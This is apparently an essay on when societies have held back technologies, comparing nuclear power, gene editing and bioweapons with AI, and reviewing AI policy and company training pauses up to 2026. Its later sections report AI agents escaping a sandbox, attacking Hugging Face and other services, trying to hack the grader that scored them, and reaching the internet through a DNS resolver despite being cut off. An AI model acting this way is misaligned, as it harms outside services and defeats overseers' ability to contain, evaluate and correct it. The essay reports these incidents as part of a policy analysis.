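The restraint may also have sustained itself. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that limiting the number of plants kept nuclear power uncompetitive, because builders didn't get the practice that normally makes a technology cheaper. Data from Eash-Gates and colleagues cast some doubt on this, because the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four standard designs they examined. But lost practice would help explain the high costs when construction resumed. The two reactors begun in 2013 at the Vogtle site in Georgia cost about $35 billion, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, compared with an initial estimate of $14 billion.

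Italy shut down all its nuclear reactors by 1990 after a referendum, while France came to produce 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and the 2000s. In China, they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. China had 58 operating reactors in 2024 and has been approving around ten more each year.

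In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger argues that AI could stagnate as undramatically as American nuclear power did, without a world government to enforce a ban. No American reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023. Regulation had made the industry unprofitable, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Someone who knew in 1978 how long the gap would last might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state, none of which happened. Most innovation in any industry happens in a few places, and when regulation crushes one of them, the work often doesn't move abroad.

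This is a good reply to people who think only a global tyranny could stop AI, but it is less convincing as a forecast. American nuclear power stagnated when its customers were losing interest, and the restraint has loosened as demand has returned. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are now investing in nuclear power to supply their data centres. The NRC has approved its first commercial reactor in nearly a decade, for TerraPower, after a technical review of less than 18 months. In March 2026 it also published a licensing rule meant to make approvals faster and cheaper, the first such rule since 1989, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026).

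### Human cloning and gene-edited babies

Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody has credibly reported cloning a human since. Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants will inherit, has been held back less successfully. On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes his team had edited. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, as BioNews' *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* recounts. China then made it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, and BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* describes the change as retrospective.

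National laws, funders and professional bodies restrain researchers and fertility clinics from editing the genes of future children, but no international inspectorate checks on them. The world learned about the gene-edited twins from journalists and He Jiankui's announcement. A clinic that wanted to keep such a birth secret might well succeed, so the absence of reported cases is weaker evidence of restraint than the absence of new reactors.

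Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considers human genetic engineering a notable example of restraint. Countries barely pursue it, although it would make them more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to hold back. But a government that began editing embryos today would wait about twenty years for the first edited children to become adults, and few governments plan that far ahead. Demand from parents has been limited too, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give the lack of medical need as one of three reasons to wait at least ten more years.

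Commercial pressure is growing. Undark (2026) names three start-ups that had considered editing embryos for pregnancies. One, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March, but its co-founder Cathy Tie now runs Origin Genomics, which, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026), aims to prove that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks. Another, Bootstrap Bio, may have planned trials in Honduras, where it could avoid American rules. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against such editing, relays this report from Bloomberg in *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Three scientific and industry bodies have responded by repeating their call for a ten-year moratorium in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

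### Biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling them. The convention has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added them, partly because their visits might expose commercial and military secrets.

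The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of the work in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people took part. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors defected in 1989. Russia admitted to it in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

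Most states have kept their promise for half a century, as far as anyone can tell, but many of them may not have wanted the weapons. Germs act slowly and unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own troops. American leaders also had nuclear weapons, which made biological ones easier to give up. Grace concedes that such weapons may not be useful. The convention therefore seems to have restrained states that had little interest in the weapons, but not the one large state that strongly wanted them.

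### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about bacteria carrying new toxins, antibiotic resistance, or genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. A year later the US National Institutes of Health made these precautions conditions for its research grants, and relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared.

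The moratorium lasted about seven months, and there is no well-documented case of anyone breaking it. It had no inspectors, but few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and a scientist who ignored the request would have risked their grants and reputation.

In this case, unlike the others, there is little doubt that people wanted the technology. Scientists badly wanted to do the experiments, and investors soon wanted them done too. The biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976, and two years later its researchers and their partners had bacteria making human insulin. The scientists held back a valuable technology, but only briefly, and they fully intended to go ahead.

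Scientific taboos can last much longer but may depend on a few people. Climate scientists long avoided research on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, one of the most respected climate scientists, published a paper on the idea. Korzekwa reports that the number of papers on the topic rose more than twentyfold within two years.

### Nuclear weapons

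In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. There are nine today. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and reports that they abandoned most of them. Some of these may never have gone far beyond discussion, but South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nuclear material in civilian plants stays there. Nuclear-armed states have also restrained others by protecting allies, controlling exports and making threats. The system has failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. A state that faced a nuclear-armed enemy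 alone wanted the bomb much more than one under American protection, which could do without it.

People draw opposite lessons from this history. Scott Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, his account of a debate that followed the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development. Gerald Monroe argued that a pause was impossible because many countries had built nuclear weapons. David Manheim replied that without treaties many more would have done so. Manheim is probably right about the number of nuclear states, but the transition would happen with the first superintelligence, whether the world ended up with nine or 25. The United States built the first nuclear bomb in about three years because it feared that Germany would build one first, and the Soviet Union followed four years later.

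The size of nuclear bombs may be a better comparison. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested, which the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. Nobody built Teller's bomb. The leading states lost little by stopping well short of what they might have achieved, because several smaller warheads on accurate missiles do more military damage than one enormous bomb. More capable AI, by contrast, is likely to stay useful to whoever has it.

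### How often restraint works

Several researchers have collected examples to show that restraint is more common than people think. Grace lists about ten areas in which concerns about safety or ethics have greatly slowed valuable work, including fracking, genetically modified food and recreational drugs, and infers that slowing a technology out of caution is commonplace. In one of these areas, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace acknowledges that the list consists of guesses. It also doesn't compare the value of each technology with the strength of the opposition.

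Grace also observes that valuable technologies are often developed late for no good reason. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. If such delays are common, economic incentives are weaker than determinists assume. But some of the slowness that looks like restraint may then be neglect, and nobody expects AI to be neglected.

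AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back out of concern for others. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading. By late 2023 it had investigated only three: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists weapons and human genetic engineering among the plausible cases it has not examined.

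Korzekwa's biggest reason for doubting even the three investigated cases is that large benefits to society don't tempt anyone unless somebody can collect them. Earlier covid vaccines might have been worth trillions of dollars to the world, but Pfizer and Moderna would not necessarily have sold more doses. Regulators, meanwhile, have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful and seldom for blocking something good.

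Maas has the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more analysis. Some look doubtful. For example, Maas suggests that American drivers gave up electric cars in the early twentieth century because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but the batteries of the time were also poor.

All three collections cover technologies that somebody held back, so they leave out failed attempts at restraint. In 1899, for example, the great powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, but less than two decades later they were bombing one another's cities from the air. Maas points to a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop but tend to forget those that nobody built, and historians may wrongly assume that the unbuilt weapons would never have worked. Nobody knows which bias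 is larger, so the collections can't provide a success rate for restraint. They do show that perceived technical failure is only one reason states and scientists give up technologies.

### How AI compares

Five features help to explain why restraint held or failed in these cases. The entries are rough judgements.

| Technology | Expected profit | Military value | Visibility of the work | Number of actors | Cost of a single violation |
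|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Uncertain after 1973 | Low | Very high | Dozens of utilities | At worst, a regional disaster |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Low for a generation | Low | Many clinics and laboratories | Harm to a few children and their descendants |
| Biological weapons | None | Disputed | Low | Dozens of capable states | Possibly an epidemic |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | High, some years away | Unclear at the time | Low, except to colleagues | A small number of laboratories | A feared outbreak |
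| Nuclear weapons | None | Very high | High for tests, lower for enrichment | A few dozen capable states | One more nuclear state |
| AI near superintelligence | Very high and immediate | Possibly decisive | High for data centres, low for research | A handful of companies, mostly in two states | Possibly the whole transition |

AI differs most from the technologies that were held back in how profitable it is to develop. A reader who replied to Heninger's *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argued that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, so governments will find it harder to win support for strict rules than they did with nuclear power. Maas likewise notes that developers have given up more easily when development was slow, the payoff was uncertain, and none of the intermediate steps were profitable. AI companies sell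 a product at almost every step. Recombinant DNA is the closest case to AI in this respect, and its moratorium lasted seven months.

A seven-month moratorium like the one of 1974 could still matter, because it would roughly double the length of the transition in the earlier example with automated research and no other restriction. The comparison is also reasonable because only a handful of companies can build frontier AI, and their leading researchers know one another. But Berg and his colleagues weren't competing for hundreds of billions of dollars, and no government thought that a few months' lead in genetics would decide the balance of power.

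The small number of AI developers is also an advantage that might not last. Alexander expects that better algorithms and cheaper chips will eventually let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers, and doubts that voters would accept a ban that covered their laptops. Reactors and bomb factories have not shrunk in this way. A compute cap could therefore become harder to enforce every year, whereas American nuclear regulation seems to have grown stronger as the industry lost its skills.

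AI development is only partly visible. A large data centre is easy to find, but its purpose may be hard to tell, as Korzekwa also warns. The Soviet biological weapons programme exploited a similar ambiguity, since much of the equipment for growing dangerous germs also makes vaccines. The record of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, is a good reason not to rely on an AI treaty without them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has inspections, did better at limiting the number of nuclear states, though alliances and threats also helped.

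A single violation would also matter more than it did with past technologies. Their risks mostly grew with the amount in use, as Korzekwa points out, so two reactors were about twice as dangerous as one. He Jiankui's experiment affected very few people and led China to tighten its law. If one company secretly built a superintelligence, there might be no second chance to enforce the rule. This is a strong objection to relying on a permanent ban but a weaker one to a delay, because a ban that someone broke after eight years would still have delayed the transition by up to eight years.

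American nuclear power is the most informative case of a country holding back a technology alone. A regulator with no mandate to stop the industry helped halt new construction for decades, which shows that doing so does not require a treaty or a police state. The United States faced little of the competitive pressure that Dafoe argues punishes countries for refusing a technology, because it could burn coal and gas instead. China also did not start building reactors on a large scale until the 2000s, whereas its AI companies are only months behind the American ones. The same kind of regulation would therefore slow AI in the United States much more reliably than in the world as a whole.

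Human cloning and gene editing are the least informative cases, because neither governments nor parents have wanted them very much. But if one of the gene-editing start-ups shows that its method is safe and parents begin to pay for it, governments will face a much harder test of restraint than they have since 2018.

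## What policy has done to the pace of AI since 2023

Since 2023 the United States has limited China's access to chips, the European Union has regulated large models, and many of the people who build frontier AI have asked for ways to slow it down. Some of these attempts at restraint affected how quickly AI advanced, but others mostly influenced discussion of it.

The clearest sign of a delay is a training run that a company postponed, since the company knows when it had meant to begin. Withholding a finished model is weaker evidence, because customers have to wait but the company's own researchers can usually keep using it, and their use is what speeds up AI research. Neither sign proves that the frontier moved more slowly, since a rival may have advanced it in the meantime. Proof would require the best models in the world to fall below the trend that earlier models set.

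Chan and colleagues report that AI's time horizon has grown faster since 2024 than it did before. Progress might have been faster still without policy, but if policy did slow it, something else more than made up the difference.

### Chip exports to China

Export controls are the most forceful measure covered here. In October 2022 the US government barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed slower versions that stayed within the rules, and a year later the government banned those as well. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue.

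The largest easing came in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. An H200 has roughly six times the processing power of an H20, so large sales would have undone much of the earlier tightening. But Chinese officials had been urging companies to buy domestic chips, and Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even before the new American limits of November 2026. Those limits led Nvidia to halt shipments to parts of Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies have rented computing power.

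The chip shortage has held back some Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, its researchers conceded that the model knew less about the world than the leading American ones because they had trained it with less computation. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Beijing is partly responsible for that delay because it had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips.

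It is harder to estimate how long the controls have delayed China. One approach starts from the four to eight months by which Chinese models trail American ones. The controls explain that whole gap if Chinese companies would otherwise have drawn level, but only part of it if they would have trailed anyway because American companies started earlier and invested more. The delay could exceed eight months only if China would otherwise have taken the lead.

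A comparison of computing power gives a similar estimate of the delay caused by export controls. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 the United States had about 75% of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. If effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, a fivefold shortage puts China about eight months behind. The controls caused only some of that shortage. If we guess that they caused half of it (measured in orders of magnitude), they have delayed China by about four months. National totals are also a poor guide to how many chips a single company can use, and they leave out chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad.

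Neither method shows the gap growing as the controls tightened. The delay may be slow to appear, since chips stay useful for years and DeepSeek trained its best-known early models on chips it could still buy legally in 2023. Distillation has also made up for some of the shortage.

The export controls have probably not delayed AI progress at the world frontier, and may have sped it up slightly. Demand for the best AI chips has exceeded supply for most of the period, so a chip that China cannot buy usually goes to another customer, often an American one. The controls would postpone the first superintelligence only if a Chinese company would otherwise have built it, or if a larger lead persuaded American companies that they could slow down and still stay ahead. The second possibility is part of Amodei's case for keeping the controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier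 Essay*, reports that Amodei supports three chip bills (the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act) and believes that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

### Electricity and building permits

American companies cannot always use the chips they buy. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with a power supply.

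Much of this shortage is physical. Manufacturers of gas turbines and large transformers have waiting lists of several years, which regulatory approval cannot shorten. But some of it comes from political decisions. Singapore paused approvals of new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and Ireland's grid operator stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In the United States, the research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion worth of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by March 2025.

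A company refused permission in one county can usually build in another. Elon Musk's xAI got its first data centre in Memphis running in 122 days, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines and using them before it had air-quality permits. A leading company also needs only a few very large training sites and can choose them from across a continent. The refusals in Dublin raised costs for cloud services in Ireland but did not stop anyone from training a frontier model in Texas. OpenAI and Anthropic cited security and alignment, not power or permits, as their reasons for postponing training in 2026.

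AI progress could still slow considerably if many places refused permits at once. Each refusal makes the remaining sites more valuable and the queue for them longer, so the effect of local opposition is likely to grow faster than the number of blocked projects.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act was the first broad law to place duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025 they have had to document new models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The maker of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026 the Commission can fine makers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

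These duties take money and staff, but they don't limit how capable a model can be, and a company doesn't need permission to start training. They also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so they largely don't cover internal use, which matters most for the transition.

Europeans have received some AI products late. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after the United States and Britain, and in 2024 Meta withheld some of its models that process images. Those delays had more to do with privacy law than with the AI Act. In both cases people elsewhere were already using the technology, so the rules slowed its spread rather than its development.

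The EU AI Act's compute threshold has remained more useful than California's because it is ten times lower, and so more likely to cover models like those Anthropic released in 2026. If European governments wanted to slow frontier development, they would already have an office that knows which models to look at. Their power to slow it would still be limited, because the companies could leave the European market.

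### The White House and new models

The American government was late to start vetting AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws, and alarm in Washington led the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump dropped one version of an executive order after the industry objected, CIO Dive reported, and signed another on 2 June.

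The order asks companies to let government agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that the order expressly bars using this section to create mandatory licensing or preclearance.

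Even a company that allowed the full 30 days could keep using the new model for research and start training the next one. The scheme might delay public access by a month without slowing frontier development.

Ten days later, acting outside the voluntary scheme, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the order. Anthropic described it as an "export controls directive" that cited national security authorities, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

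The Commerce Department withdrew the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restriction was the first government action to cause a company to suspend general access to a model.

This episode is strong evidence against the idea that governments always move too slowly for AI. A department used its existing powers, and a frontier model disappeared from the market at once. It is weaker evidence that the government slowed frontier development, because Anthropic had already trained both models and still had them. Applying the order strictly to employees would have kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from using its best research tools, which could have slowed its work, but the public accounts describe only customers losing access.

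### From an open letter to a training pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. A few weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter, and companies often leave gaps between large training runs for their own reasons. The letter led politicians and journalists to discuss a pause, but there is no sign that it delayed a model.

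Amodei now supports slowing down but thinks doing so made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling systems that can. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

By early 2026 the companies seemed to be moving further from a pause. In February Anthropic rolled back its promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But in June Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a similar memo a week later,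 according to Gizmodo.

Then OpenAI lost control of some of its own systems. On 20 July it discovered that its AI agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Thousands of agents had escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for testing unreleased models, and hundreds of them had joined the attack (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). The attack was unrelated to their assigned task. Some agents tried to hack the grader that scored their work.

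The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei treats it as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other is AI's growing role in building its successors. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the entire internet.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, appeared in the same month. Its signatories asked for tools to slow AI down rather than an immediate slowdown, and argued that industry and governments "may need the option to buy time". They included Amodei, Pachocki, the chief scientists of Anthropic and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows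 for safety slowdown* (2026).

The signatories wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. At about the same time, OpenAI did slow down alone. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It had also stopped all runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

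OpenAI was also concerned about Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability, so it stopped some work on the model and delayed its wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

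These delays were real, and OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". One permanent burden is the company's new monitoring system, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If OpenAI monitored all its work this way, and effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, the monitoring would cause a one-time delay of about a month.

OpenAI paused some of its largest and riskiest runs, but its researchers continued with other experiments. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). A company that keeps experimenting during a pause can still discover better algorithms and apply them when the large runs resume.

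Anthropic, meanwhile, carried on, having published a 186-page report four days before OpenAI's account appeared. The report argued that Anthropic's most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards it set out (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, argued that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

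### Amodei's two essays

In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance. The steps could overlap, and Anthropic committed to the first immediately.

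Amodei, who was not proposing to halt training, thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on alignment. Altman soon backed the idea and accepted that it would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

OpenAI paused again after another failure. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses. OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, and this time it also stopped all inference for them, so nobody could run them even for research. Kahn notes that this was the first such incident OpenAI had disclosed since improving its security in August.

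On 23 October OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment* and announced that it had resumed training and internal use, with no internet access for frontier training (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*). The pause therefore lasted less than five weeks, which is consistent with reports of eleven days. OpenAI later said the competitive disadvantage was real, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展"踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch. It still introduced an improved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

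Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by "at least six weeks, from November to January". This was the most important of several voluntary steps that Amodei (2026) reported on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei was willing to postpone the run further if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

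| Company and start | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and the wider release of Astra | The run was still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and use of its most capable models | Less than five weeks |
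| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

Of everything governments and companies have tried since 2023, these pauses most resemble a delay of the frontier. But a training run that starts six weeks late sets even its own company back by less than six weeks, because researchers keep improving their methods while they wait. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could slow the company for longer than the delay itself.

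The announced pauses also did not overlap, so at least one of the two leading companies was free to advance the frontier throughout. Anthropic was training while OpenAI paused in the summer and early autumn, and OpenAI had resumed by the time Anthropic's delay began. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With margins that small, Anthropic gave up a lot by delaying, but a competitor could also soon make the advances it had put off.

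Amodei announced a smaller rule that bears more directly on self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks this would effectively limit the recursive part of recursive self-improvement. The rule lengthens what Ord calls the generation time, but not by much. If a generation takes three months, 14 days adds about 15%, and the previous model can continue the research during the pause. Amodei calls the rule a limited delay and wants a legal minimum of more than 60 days.

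A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and loosening the limit as confidence in safety techniques grew. One possible measure was perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but Pachocki conceded that it is hard to compare between laboratories, according to 凤凰网. Reece observes that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders are more concerned with how far it goes. OpenAI's limit might therefore have no effect until the transition was nearly over, whereas a speed limit could lengthen the entire transition.

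Anthropic's restraint has to be weighed against its contribution to the race. Amodei believes that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, though he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that this strategy encourages others to race to superintelligence too, and considers Anthropic's safety practices too weak to justify it. If he is right, six weeks of restraint in the winter of 2026 offsets only a little of the speedup that Anthropic's earlier models helped to cause.

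### Evaluators, antitrust law and Congress

The first step of Amodei's plan is under way. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November. Evaluators do not slow a company down by watching it, but they could confirm a pause, which matters if companies are ever to pause together. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked that its models were really switched off in September.

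A joint pause by AI companies may be illegal in the United States, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output and a joint limit on AI progress might count as such an agreement. On 18 September, six days after Axios covered Amodei's first essay, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety.

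The plaintiffs may well lose, because several people can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. But the suit gives every company's lawyers a reason to prefer pauses that the company decides on alone, and those are the pauses rivals can most easily exploit. Competition policy has therefore made it harder for companies to slow down together, though nobody designed it with AI in mind.

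Only a government can remove that obstacle for certain, by requiring all the companies to slow down or permitting them to agree to do so. Amodei wants a federal law that includes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He would leave states free to go further in most areas. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

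*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
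- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of the three is law, so none has slowed AI development yet, but they would affect the transition differently. Requiring approval before release would still let a company use an unapproved model for research, unless the regulator also had power over internal use. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating the speed of development, but most of its provisions would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it early in 2027, they would take effect in the second half of 2028. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated, or close to it, by then.

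### How governments have sped AI up

The same governments have also promoted AI development, often to help the economy or compete with China. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in incentives for building semiconductor factories in the United States. A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI chips, in the year they start using it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres.

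Procurement can also weaken a company's restrictions on its own models. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department could then no longer use Anthropic's products. Other companies could see that they too might lose government business if they refused.

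Deregulation has worked in the same direction. On returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered burdensome, but an industry commentator told CPO Magazine that this had not become binding law by the time of the June order. The Justice Department also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Even the June order on vetting helps developers by steering federal grants towards companies that use AI to detect software vulnerabilities, as Tom's Hardware reported.

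Showing that these measures sped up frontier AI development is at least as hard as showing that the others delayed it. Reporting a training run takes a company very little time, so abolishing the requirement saves little. Colorado's law concerns the use of AI in decisions about jobs and loans, and hardly affects research. Though large for a government, the subsidies are small compared with the industry's own investment. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested around $400 billion in 2025, about ten times the CHIPS Act's manufacturing incentives. Faster permits and the tax deduction probably had more effect than the other measures, because they made it easier to get the electricity and capital that companies were short of.

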